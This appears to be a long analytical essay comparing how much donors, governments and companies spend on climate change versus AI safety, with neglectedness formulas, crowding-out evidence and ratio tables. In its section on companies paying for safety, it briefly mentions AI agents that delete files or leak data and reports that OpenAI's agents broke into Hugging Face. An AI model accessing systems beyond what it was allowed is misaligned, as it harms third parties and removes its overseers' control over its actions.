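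Public opinion may have mattered more than either side's money. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), in The Intercept, reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Fortune (2026) had already concluded in June, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little for their money. Leading the Future is a $140 million network, so it may have plenty left for the next elections.

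Public First's $63 million should not count as philanthropy, although it is on the side that many AI safety donors prefer. Part of it came from an AI company that the new rules would affect, though perhaps less than they would affect its rivals. The money on both sides came largely from the technology industry, so it is hard to describe the contest as donors against companies. An organisation that depends on Public First's backers would also struggle to present itself as independent of the industry.

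### The money there is to steer

Climate donors try to increase climate finance, which totals roughly $2 trillion a year. Most of it buys things that cut emissions, like solar farms and electric cars, so more of it generally means less warming. In AI, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. Much of it pays for data centres and chips, which make AI systems more capable and more widely available, but the risks that AI safety donors worry about come from those same systems.

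Steering therefore arguably means different things in the two fields. A climate donor succeeds when a subsidy leads a bank to lend more to wind farms. An AI safety donor wants companies to test models before release, protect them from thieves and hold back the ones they can't control, and gains nothing from persuading Microsoft to build another data centre. A rule that delayed a dangerous model by six months might do a lot of good while moving hardly any money, so dollars moved per dollar donated would be the wrong measure of success.

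The contrast is partly a result of what people count. Climate finance leaves out fossil fuels, which still attract around $1 trillion of investment a year. Climate donors also try to stop harmful projects, as the Beyond Coal campaign does, so a fair counterpart to the $725 billion would be all energy investment, clean and dirty. AI spending is not purely harmful either. The same data centres can run medical research and safety research, and Resolution's plan depends on capable AI models. Someone who expects large benefits from AI might consider much of the $725 billion well spent.

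Companies also have their own reasons to pay for safety. Customers won't trust an AI agent that deletes their files or leaks their data, and a serious accident can bring lawsuits and new laws. If reliability sells, some of the $725 billion already buys safeguards, and donors who pay for similar work may only save the companies money. This objection is strong for failures that customers notice. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or when a failure is so rare that a company can skip the precaution for years without an accident. Competition also discourages precautions, because a company that waits to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. The case for donations is strongest where the harm would fall on people who are not the company's customers.

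The amount of money can matter in AI too. If rules or public pressure led the four companies to devote 1% of their planned capital spending to safety, that would be about $7 billion a year, nearly four times what all AI safety donors expected to give in 2026.

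## Which money should count when two causes are compared?

Governments and companies spend far more on climate change than on AI safety, and it isn't obvious how a comparison of donations should treat that money. It could make a donated dollar less useful, because governments and companies have already paid for the best projects. It could make no difference, because donors pay for things that nobody else would. It could also make the dollar more useful, because influencing a big budget achieves more than influencing a small one. Each view leads to a different formula, and the formulas can rank the same two causes in opposite orders.

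### Three formulas and an invented example

Let P be the money that donors give to a cause each year, and O the money from everyone else.

If philanthropic and other money are substitutes, a dollar does the same good whoever spends it. A vaccine protects a child equally well whether a foundation or a health ministry bought it. With the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours assumes, the total good done is k × log(P + O), where P is philanthropic spending and O is other spending, so the next donated dollar adds k / (P + O).

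If donations and other money do separate jobs, the size of O doesn't matter. For example, a defence ministry may spend billions on keeping its nuclear weapons safe, but it won't pay a group that campaigns for it to have fewer. The good that donors do is then j × log P, where j measures how big and solvable their part of the problem is, and the next donated dollar is worth j / P.

If donations steer the other money (O), a 10% increase in giving (P) shifts roughly the same share of O whether O is large or small. An adviser who redirects 1% of a $1 billion budget moves ten times as much money as one who redirects 1% of a $100 million budget. Donors move s × O × log P in total, where s is how easily they can influence the other money, and the next donated dollar moves s × O / P.

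Suppose flood protection receives $5 million a year from donors and $1 billion from everyone else, while a rare disease receives $10 million from each. Suppose k, j and s are the same for both causes.

| | Floods | Rare disease | Where the next donated dollar goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, 1 / (P + O) | 1/1,005 | 1/20 | Rare disease, by about 50 times |
| Separate jobs, 1 / P | 1/5 | 1/10 | Floods, by 2 times |
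| Steering, O / P | 200 | 1 | Floods, by 200 times |

The ranking reverses even though the problems and the sums stay the same. The separate-jobs and steering formulas can also give opposite rankings. If donors gave $20 million to flood protection instead of $5 million, the disease would come out ahead by two to one under the separate-jobs formula, but floods would still come out ahead by 50 to one under the steering formula.

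The steering formula measures the money moved, not the good it does. If returns diminish for governments as they do for donors, an extra dollar for floods does about a fiftieth as much good as an extra dollar for the disease, which cuts the advantage of floods from 200 times to about 4. When O is much larger than P, O almost cancels out of the calculation, and the value of steering depends mostly on 1 / P. Anyone who ranks causes by O / P alone is assuming that the billionth dollar of public money does as much good as the millionth.

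### When a little of the other money overlaps

In most causes, other money partly substitutes for donations and partly does a separate job. We can therefore multiply it by a weight w, the share of it that does what donations do. The next donated dollar is then worth k / (P + wO). Setting w to 1 gives the substitutes formula, and setting it to 0 gives the separate-jobs formula, provided that donors' part of the problem is the same size in both causes.

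In the example, the ranking changes when w is about 0.005. If 1% of the flood money pays for the same work as donations, the disease becomes the better choice by a factor of about 1.5. A very large O can therefore change the ranking even if nearly all of it is irrelevant to donors, so showing that governments and donors mostly do different things isn't enough to justify leaving government money out.

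The weight also varies within a cause. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models in much the same way as some groups funded by donations. Its budget should probably count heavily for a donor interested in testing, but it should hardly count for a donor who wants to support a group that criticises the British government's AI policy.

### The argument over nuclear war

The view that all money should count has the most written support. The EA Forum entry on neglectedness takes this view, and 80,000 Hours has asked, "How many people, or dollars, are currently being dedicated to solving the problem?"

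Vasco Grilo applied this approach in a February 2024 forum post, arguing that donors who want to reduce the risk of human extinction should focus on AI instead of nuclear war. He estimated yearly spending on nuclear risk at about $4 billion, based on 80,000 Hours' guess of $1 billion to $10 billion. For AI he counted $114 million in 2023, including $32 million from companies. By those figures, nuclear risk received about 35 times as much money as AI.

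A commenter whom Grilo addresses as Johannes objected that the comparison set mostly government spending on nuclear risk against mostly donated money for AI. He is almost certainly Johannes Ackva, who has led Founders Pledge's climate work since 2020, according to his staff profile, *Johannes Ackva*. Johannes put philanthropic giving on nuclear risk at about $30 million a year. Grilo's AI figure included about $80 million from outside the companies, most of it from donors. If only these amounts count, AI receives about 2.7 times as much money as nuclear risk, which makes nuclear risk the more neglected problem.

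Ackva argued that adding up different types of money is a poor way to judge philanthropic neglectedness. Governments spend heavily on nuclear risk, but almost none of the money goes to independent groups, which leaves many obvious projects undone. Grilo replied that these projects may lack money for reasons that are hard to see. He expected returns to diminish as overall spending rises, because otherwise the government would pay for the projects that donors now support.

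Ackva thought this was the crux. He thought the most valuable giving in such fields often pays people to challenge, advise or lobby the government, which the government can't pay them to do. In line with the steering model, he also suggested that growing public spending can make donations more attractive if the extra money does little good by itself but donors can influence its use.

Ackva has the better argument on advocacy. Grilo's reply assumes that governments seek out and fund the most useful projects, but they have little reason to fund their critics and often give little weight to foreigners or future generations. Grilo's argument works better for vaccines or flood barriers, which officials want anyway.

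Grilo also made a point that is harder to answer. If neglectedness counts only donated money, scale should count only the part of the problem that donations can address. In the formulas above, j may be much smaller than k. Perhaps independent groups can affect only a small part of the risk of nuclear war. Neither of them estimated how large that part is.

On the figures in the exchange, Ackva's case that nuclear risk is more neglected than AI holds only if w is below about 1.3%, meaning that less than about 1.3% of the other money does the same work as donations. Both sets of figures are uncertain. Ackva called the $1 billion to $10 billion range a wild guess, and noted that a similar count for AI might include government departments that regulate technology and reach billions. 80,000 Hours put philanthropic spending on nuclear risk at $57 million to $190 million in 2021. If the true figure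 is near the top of that range, AI is more neglected even when only donations are counted.

Counting different money changed Grilo's funding ratio by a factor of 94 but hardly affected his conclusion, because he estimated that AI was about 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction in a given year. Ackva thought the basic conclusion would stand.

However, Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, while skilled forecasters in a tournament put it at about 3.6 in a million. Another commenter objected that most of the risk probably comes from events that Grilo's models leave out. With the forecasters' figure and Grilo's estimate for AI, one in 100,000 a year, AI is only 2.8 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. If both problems are equally easy to work on, counting all money then favours AI by about 100 times,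 while counting only donations makes the two about equal. The choice of which money to count matters most when the problems are similar in size or when nobody knows which is larger.

### Can governments pay their critics?

Governments give money to charities, including some that criticise them, so the separate-jobs model needs evidence that public money changes what a group does. *Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?*, a study of organisations in Europe, found that government funding reduces their political activity by a substantial and statistically significant amount. A group may fear losing its grant if it becomes too radical, even if no official threatens to withdraw it. Some earlier research found that government funding can encourage political activity, so the evidence is mixed.

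Explicit rules can have a similar effect. In February 2016 the British government announced that organisations could not use its grants to lobby government or Parliament, according to *Preventing the Government-Funded Charity Sector Lobbying Government*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, a research website about the tobacco industry. The government paused the plan two months later after charities objected. American rules generally bar charities from spending federal grants on lobbying Congress. Charities under such rules can still campaign with donated money, which makes donations more useful than grants for that purpose.

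The same question applies to company spending. Climate donors have argued about it under *Nuclear power advocacy*, a forum post that criticises philanthropic support for nuclear power. The critic suggested that such donations duplicate promotion by industry and government. An organisation that supports nonprofits in the field replied that companies have strong reasons to develop potentially profitable technologies, but weaker reasons to pay for independent research that might complicate their plans. It added that some of its grantees had opposed cost-overrun insurance for nuclear projects, which the industry wanted. This suggests that those grantees weren't merely duplicating the industry's lobbying, though it doesn't show that all the grantees are equally independent.

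Founders Pledge mostly relies on the steering model. In *An update to our thinking on climate change*, Ackva concluded that donors should fund charities "with leverage on global emissions". Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* similarly recommends policy advocacy on other global risks as a way to influence society's resources. This is a reason to support advocacy within a cause, but it doesn't by itself show that the cause with the largest budget is the best one. To judge that, a donor would also need to know how easily advocacy can change the budget and how much good the change would do.

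### Counting by solution instead of by problem

In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linda Linsefors suggests asking instead how much money goes to a particular solution. Hundreds of millions of dollars go to preventing nuclear war each year, but only a small part pays for ways to limit the damage afterwards, such as research by the nonprofit ALLFED on foods that don't need sunlight. Founders Pledge similarly argues that donors have severely neglected work on stopping a nuclear war from growing after the first weapon has gone off.

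Her approach fits the way many donors already choose charities. Development aid totals nearly $200 billion a year, but a charity that distributes malaria nets can still lack the money to reach some villages. Her approach also avoids counting money that has little to do with the donor's aim, since much official aid serves political goals besides helping the poor.

But a solution can be neglected because it isn't very good. In his post on nuclear war, Grilo, who worked for ALLFED as a contractor, argued that new food sources would cost more per life saved than distributing existing food to the people who needed it. If countries stopped trading, food from a new factory might never reach the poorest ones. Another commenter replied that countries confident of producing enough food would be less likely to stop trading. On Grilo's view, the small budget for new foods is partly reasonable, while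 his critic would see it as a missed opportunity, and the size of the budget doesn't show which of them is right.

Linsefors's climate example shows how easily a donor can misjudge what is neglected. She wrote that only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests, but a commenter pointed out that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. ClimateWorks' breakdown of foundation grants broadly supports the commenter.

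A solution, like a problem, can be defined narrowly or broadly. One commenter gave the example of a start-up that used an unusual molecule to detect substances in samples. It had almost no competitors among firms that used that molecule, but a great many among firms that sold tests. A charity's relevant competitors are the other groups that could produce the same result, whatever method they use.

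Broad categories are also useful. Another commenter noted that someone choosing a career can plan to work on a problem for 10 or 20 years, but the best solution may change in that time. A foundation that hires specialist staff faces the same difficulty. Linsefors's question is more useful for a donor choosing a single grant, as long as the donor also asks why others haven't paid for the work.

### Causes with too little money

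The formulas give absurd results for the smallest causes. If nobody gives to a problem, the separate-jobs formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. Saulius Šimčikas explains in *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) why this is wrong in practice. He had considered working on problems such as the treatment of bait fish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, which almost nobody worked on. A new group would have to learn everything from scratch, hire beginners and persuade donors to care about a problem they had never heard of. By contrast, a donor to suicide hotlines can find experienced organisations and people who know how to train others.

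The size of the gift therefore matters. If it costs $1 million to build a working team, a donor who gives $100,000 and persuades nobody else to join may achieve almost nothing, while a donor who gives $3 million may do a lot of good. Several small donors could each see a poor opportunity in a cause that would be an excellent one if they pooled their money. Šimčikas considers this a minor argument against new causes, because an early attempt also shows whether the cause is worth more money. The argument is weaker in fields with established organisations, which now include climate and AI safety, though parts of each may still lack them.

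Nuclear security shows how hard it is to interpret an unfunded opportunity. The MacArthur Foundation was the field's largest philanthropic funder, and its grants had supported work that led to the Nunn–Lugar Act, the American law that paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. In 2020 it decided to leave the field, and total philanthropic giving fell from about $50 million to $30 million a year. The FTX Future Fund planned to replace about $10 million of the lost funding but collapsed before it could.

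Some outsiders thought MacArthur had good reasons to leave nuclear security, since its grants had achieved too little for the money. An outside evaluation had found no clear path from its later work on bomb materials to its long-term goals. But the evaluators warned against applying that result to nuclear security as a whole, and according to one account, MacArthur left because of internal politics and changing priorities. If that account is right, the funding gap is weak evidence of how good the remaining opportunities are.

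### How one funder's money changes another's

All three formulas assume that other funders keep giving the same amount when a donor adds money. Crowding out makes that assumption false. If a city cuts its flood budget by 60 cents for every dollar from a foundation, each dollar adds only 40 cents to flood protection. If the city cuts a full dollar, the gift adds nothing to flood protection. The city may then spend the money it saved on schools, in which case the foundation has in effect paid for schools.

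Most economic research covers the opposite case, the effect of government grants on private donations. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the results of earlier studies in *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017). When government support rose, donations fell in about two-thirds of the estimates and increased in a third. For each extra dollar of government support, donations fell by an average of 64 cents in experiments but rose by about 6 cents in studies of actual giving. Much of the difference may arise because people in an experiment can usually see what the government contributes, while real donors often don't know.

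Charities may also seek less money after receiving a grant. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne, in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of government grants. Nearly all of the fall came from charities that reduced their fundraising. A large foundation gift could have a similar effect if the charity then stopped applying for public money.

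In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (2014), Garth Heutel used American charities' tax returns to test whether government grants affect private donations and whether donations affect grants. He found that grants attracted donations, as they would if donors saw a grant as a sign of quality. His estimates also suggested that donations reduced grants, the effect that matters most for the three formulas, but this result was not statistically significant.

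Health aid gives more direct evidence on how governments respond to outside money. Chunling Lu and colleagues, in *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010), estimated that governments cut their own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. Aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with higher government spending. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data in *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?* (2012) and concluded that the evidence for cuts was not robust because it depended on outliers and conflicting data. If Lu and colleagues are right, their results suggest that crowding out depends on who receives the money.

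Crowding out would have to be very large to reverse the ranking in the first row of the table. If it took away 64% of every gift to the rare disease and nothing from gifts to flood protection, the rare disease's advantage would fall from about 50 times to 18. The two would be equal only if crowding out reached about 98%. When causes are closer together, crowding out of 64% could easily change the ranking.

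A gift can also draw in money from other donors, as when a new donor's gift to a group allows Good Ventures to give that group more. The next dollar is then worth more than any of the formulas would give, but only until the group has all the money it can use.

### What evidence would decide

The three formulas predict different results when public spending rises and donations stay the same. If a government doubles a budget that is already much larger than donors' giving, the next donated dollar should do about half as much good under the substitutes formula and just as much under the separate-jobs formula. Under the steering formula, it should move twice as much money. Researchers could test these predictions by finding cases where a budget rose for reasons unrelated to donors and comparing what similar grants achieved before and after.

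Britain's extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute may provide such a case. If the institute starts doing the tests that donors now pay for, donations for testing will become less useful, as the substitutes formula predicts. If it gives outside groups more chances to influence its spending, the steering formula will look better. One case won't show which formula is right, partly because the institute may also hire the outside groups' best staff, which would make those groups less effective under either formula.

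Funders could also follow up with the applicants they turn down to learn whether their money was needed. The Alignment Project's organisers could ask the 41 shortlisted applicants they rejected whether they later did the work and who paid for it. If most found money from universities or governments, much of the project's money probably replaced funds available elsewhere. The rejected applicants may have been weaker, so a fairer test would compare funded and rejected applicants with nearly equal scores, or choose between such applicants by lottery.

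The steering formula holds only if a campaign moves about the same percentage of a large budget as of a small one. A donor who runs similar campaigns in large and small American states could test this by checking whether they move the same percentage of each state's budget or roughly the same number of dollars. Larger budgets may attract more lobbyists, in which case each campaign would move a smaller share.

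Grilo would prefer to move away from neglectedness and estimate the cost-effectiveness of particular projects directly. That would help, especially for narrow choices, but it wouldn't avoid the question of which money counts, because estimating what a grant achieves still requires an assumption about whether someone else would have paid for the work.

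## How large is the gap under each way of counting?

Climate received more donated money than AI safety on every count of total giving, from about 3 to 75 times as much, depending on the year and on which donors are counted. If money from governments, banks and households is included, climate received roughly a thousand times as much or more. AI safety leads on one measure, the amount of other people's money that each donated dollar could try to influence, and only if that money includes technology companies' spending on data centres and chips.

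| What the comparison counts | Climate, $ billions | AI safety, $ billions | Climate divided by AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, both in 2024 | 11.7 to 18.4 | 0.245 | 48 to 75 |
| Donations, climate in 2024 and AI safety in 2025 | 11.7 to 18.4 | 0.566 | 21 to 33 |
| Donations, climate in 2024 and AI safety expected in 2026 | 11.7 to 18.4 | 1.852 | 6 to 10 |
| The same, but only foundations' giving to climate | 6 | 1.852 | 3 |
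| All money outside the AI companies, 2025 | 2,060 | 0.665 to 0.840 | 2,500 to 3,100 |
| All money outside the AI companies, climate in 2025 and AI safety expected in 2026 | 2,060 | 1.951 to 2.287 | 900 to 1,060 |
| Other money per donated dollar, counting only government budgets for AI safety | 2,008 ÷ (11.7 to 18.4) = $109 to $172 | (0.099 to 0.435) ÷ 1.852 = $0.05 to $0.23 | 460 to 3,200 |
| Other money per donated dollar, counting four companies' planned capital spending | $109 to $172 | 725 ÷ 1.852 = $391 | 0.3 to 0.4 (AI safety ahead by 2.3 to 3.6 times) |

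The low figure for governments covers only Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the American testing centre. The high figure adds NIST's other AI work and the British, Canadian and Australian research programmes, counting their multi-year sums in a single year. For 2026 it also includes all of Britain's extra £120 million.

### Matching the years and the donors

Only 2024 has figures for both climate and AI safety, and it is the worst-documented year for AI safety. The $245 million total for AI safety leaves out some policy grants and smaller funders, so the estimate that climate received 48 to 75 times as much is probably too high. Coefficient Giving's own comparison implied an AI total of $450 million to $750 million, which would mean climate received 16 to 41 times as much.

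The later rows compare new AI figures with older climate figures. If climate giving grew by 30% in 2025, as foundation giving did the year before, the 2025 ratio would be between 27 and 42 instead of between 21 and 33. Missing climate data could change the 2026 ratio even more, because two years of data are missing.

The climate and AI safety totals also count different donors. ClimateWorks' range includes an estimate of what millions of individuals gave, while the *AI safety funder bulletin* adds up only named funders, so it would miss an engineer's $50,000 gift made directly to an AI safety group. Counting only foundations on the climate side makes the comparison fairer and cuts the ratio to 11 for 2025 and about 3 for 2026. But this narrower comparison leaves out the billions of dollars that individuals give to climate work.

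By November 2026, Manifund's database listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, with dated grants going back to 2007. Climate donors gave three to five times that in 2024 alone. The database is still growing, and *Announcing Trace* reported a total of $2.8 billion when the database launched in August. Some of the increase is new giving, and some is probably older grants that Manifund has since found.

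Corrections to individual rows of the bulletin's table change the ratio much less. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million in grants went to AI, so the bulletin's $35 million is roughly $6 million too high. But the table also omits the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that made $7 million of grants in 2025, so the two errors roughly cancel. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million rather than the bulletin's $409 million raises the 2025 ratio to between 23 and 36. Adding the $870 million that foundations gave to climate adaptation instead raises it to between 22 and 34.

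### Policy and research only

A closer comparison would leave out the climate work that has no counterpart in AI safety, such as protecting forests.

We can roughly estimate current funding for each strategy by multiplying its average share of grants for 2019 to 2023, from Esmaeili and colleagues, by the $6 billion that foundations gave in 2024. This assumes the shares haven't changed much, and they may not have. Sustainable finance, the fastest-growing of the "enabling" strategies, nearly tripled over the period, but so did foundation giving as a whole, so its share stayed about the same.

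Climate policy and advocacy received 19% to 31% of the money, depending on what is counted, which would be about $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion in 2024. The lower figure covers public engagement, governance, diplomacy and legal work, and the higher one also includes sustainable finance and opposition to fossil fuels.

The AI figure is harder to find. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations that do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Assuming each person costs $150,000 to $300,000 a year including overheads, these groups spend $73 million to $147 million a year, or $1.6 million to $3.3 million per organisation. This estimate is plausible next to the grants in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, which include two to GovAI in February 2025 totalling $3.4 million and $2.3 million to Global Shield, which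 advocates on global catastrophic risks.

A second method gives a higher figure. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety in 2023, so governance received 43% of the two combined. Applying that share to all 2025 donations gives $242 million for governance. This is almost certainly too high, because it leaves nothing for training and other fieldbuilding, the largest category in the paper's list of grants.

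For policy and advocacy, dividing the climate range by the AI range gives a ratio between about 5 and 25. The cause labels in Manifund's database are too unreliable to narrow that estimate.

Including research makes the gap much smaller. ClimateWorks puts general climate research in a mixed category called "other strategies", along with work on health, air quality and innovation. Adding that whole category raises the climate figure to 43% of foundation giving, or $2.6 billion. Nearly all AI safety giving pays for research, training or policy, so the comparable AI safety figure is close to the full total. Climate then gets 4.6 times as much as AI safety got in 2025, and 1.4 times as much as AI safety is expected to get in 2026.

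The ratio of 1.4 is the least certain figure here. "Other strategies" includes plenty that isn't research, which makes the climate figure too high. But the count leaves out individuals' gifts to universities and all core support, which climate groups can spend as they like. Adding core support alone would raise the climate figure to $3.2 billion and the ratio to 1.7.

### Subsidy instead of full cost

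The "thousand to one" result comes from comparing the full price of every solar farm and electric car with grants and public budgets that earn no return.

Climate Policy Initiative doesn't estimate the extra cost of low-carbon purchases, but its breakdown by instrument gives a rough measure of public subsidy. Abraham and colleagues count $134 billion in grants and $51 billion in concessional public loans, which have easier terms than a bank would offer. Only the discount on those loans is a subsidy, so the subsidy from both is between $134 billion and $185 billion. That range leaves out tax credits and guaranteed electricity prices that repay investors later, so total subsidy may well be higher.

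Using this range instead of $2,060 billion cuts the 2025 ratio from 2,500–3,100 to about 160–280, and the 2026 ratio from about 1,000 to 59–95. So more than nine-tenths of the "thousand to one" ratio comes from counting loans, company investment and household purchases in full.

### Adding the companies' safety spending

Any figure for the companies' own safety work is an assumption. A low estimate is $240 million a year, enough to pay 100 safety researchers at each of four companies $600,000 a year. A high estimate is about $7 billion, or 1% of the $725 billion in the table.

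The low assumption about company spending barely changes the comparison for 2026, and climate still gets 815 to 940 times as much as AI safety when all its money counts. The high assumption reduces that to about 220 times, or to between 14 and 20 times if only public subsidy counts on the climate side.

A wider definition of safety can shrink the gap almost without limit. One forum commenter argued that all of Alphabet's $203 billion in operating expenses for 2022 could count as AI safety spending, because the company does not want to end the world. Another replied that AI safety spending totaled a few hundred million dollars, and that safety specialists' work was very different from that of ordinary Google staff. The first commenter answered that programmers who never mention alignment still spend their careers trying to make code do what people want.

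On that definition, climate gets only about 10 times as much as AI safety. If the climate total includes only public subsidy, AI safety gets slightly more.

The remark is more reasonable than it sounds, because climate finance counts the full price of electric cars under a similar rule. But an electric car emits less than the petrol car it replaces, while much of Alphabet's budget, such as the cost of selling advertisements, does not reduce the risks from AI in any comparable way. A narrower rule might count engineers who make AI models more reliable. That would still include far more people than the safety teams.

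### Money to influence

Climate donors have $109 to $172 of other money to influence for each dollar they give. AI safety donors have at most 23 cents if the other money means government safety budgets, or $391 if it means the four companies' capital spending.

The result depends on how much of the $725 billion donors could affect. AI safety stays ahead if they could affect at least 28% to 44% of it, depending on which end of the climate range is right. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and no rule or campaign is likely to affect all of the rest. Climate spending has the same problem, because many purchases would go ahead whatever donors did.

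The AI count already includes risky investment. If the climate count also includes the roughly $1 trillion a year that goes into fossil fuels, there is $163 to $257 of other money for every dollar donated to climate. This reduces AI safety's lead to between 1.5 and 2.4 times.

Growth in AI safety giving would reduce the lead further. If the companies' investment stayed at $725 billion and climate's figures didn't change, AI safety's original lead would disappear once its donors gave between $4.2 billion and $6.6 billion a year. The measure falls as a field raises more donations, so a donor who used it alone would move away from AI safety partly because other donors had started giving to it.

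### Testing the ratio of donations

The expected total for 2026 is the least certain figure in the donation rows. The next table changes one or more assumptions at a time and uses the full climate range of $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | AI safety giving, $ billions | Climate divided by AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin's forecast for 2026 | 1.852 | 6 to 10 |
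| Without the OpenAI Foundation | 1.602 | 7 to 11 |
| Also without Longview and Macroscopic, the other doubtful forecasts | 1.302 | 9 to 14 |
| Coefficient Giving pays each year's grants over two years | 1.557 | 8 to 12 |
| Without the three doubtful forecasts, and with grants paid over two years | 1.007 | 12 to 18 |
| Climate giving grows 30% in 2025 and again in 2026 | 1.852 | 11 to 17 |
| AI safety giving doubles again in 2027, climate giving stays the same | 3.704 | 3 to 5 |

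Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation changes the ratio by only about one, because its $250 million is 13% of the forecast. The gap between what donors promise and what they pay may make a larger difference. According to the bulletin, the Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September but had paid out only about a quarter of that. If AI safety grants follow the same pattern, donors will promise far more in 2026 than their grantees receive.

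Climate philanthropy has a similar problem. Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion through the Bezos Earth Fund, founded in 2020. The fund has allocated 28% of that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (2026), and has four years left to spend the rest. It gave $183 million in 2025 and expects to give at least $400 million in 2026, but it would need to give about $1.8 billion a year to finish on time. Its grants also cover nature conservation and food systems.

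If ClimateWorks had counted Bezos's pledge in full in 2020, as Coefficient Giving does with its own grants, foundation giving that year would have been about $12 billion instead of $2.3 billion. The first table therefore compares climate payments with AI promises. The second table corrects for most of this by spreading Coefficient Giving's grants over two years, which raises the 2026 ratio from 6–10 to 8–12. The 2025 ratio rises more, from 21–33 to 26–41, because fewer earlier grants were still being paid out.

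The growth assumptions are also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative is winding down its climate work and that Bill Gates has cut staff at his climate organisation. But MacKenzie Scott gave more than $1 billion to environmental groups in 2025, well above her earlier giving and nearly twice the bulletin's total for AI safety that year. Some of that money went to causes other than climate, but a few donors like her can change the climate total by more than all AI safety donors give together.

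There are few AI safety figures for 2027. Astralis aims to make $100 million in grants that year, about the same as it planned to raise in 2026, so another doubling is possible but far from certain. Under the assumptions least favourable to AI safety (climate funding grows 30% a year, the doubtful forecasts are left out and grants are spread over two years), the ratio in 2026 would be between 20 and 31, about the same as in 2025.

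### Results that hold and results that reverse

Climate donors outspend AI safety donors in every row of both tables. The claim that they give "twenty times more" is roughly right for 2025, too low for 2024 if the $245 million figure is close to correct, and probably too high for 2026. A current estimate is that climate receives roughly 6 to 18 times as much as AI safety, or 3 times as much if only foundations count.

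Climate also receives more total money than AI safety under every definition except the one that counts all of Alphabet's spending as safety spending and only subsidy as climate spending. Under the other definitions, the ratio of climate money to AI safety money ranges from 14 to more than 3,000.

Whether climate or AI has more money to influence per donated dollar depends on what counts as AI money. Climate has more if AI money means government safety budgets, and less if it means company investment. For policy and research, climate foundations gave 1.4 times as much as AI safety funders in 2026, but they would fall behind if AI safety giving doubled again in 2027 and climate giving stayed flat.

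Neither table uses an estimate of harm, so the ratios don't show which problem is larger. In the same forum exchange, a commenter compared one published model's estimate of 83 million excess deaths from climate change by 2100 with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from AI. In a population of 8 billion, a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 80 million. Both the climate and AI estimates are open to dispute.

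Suppose a donor accepts the estimate of 83 million deaths from climate change, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.05% and counts only people alive today. Expected deaths from climate change would then be about 21 times those from AI, which matches the low end of the 2025 giving ratio. A donor who instead accepts the survey's 5% would expect about five times as many deaths from AI as from climate change, and would consider AI safety badly underfunded at that ratio.
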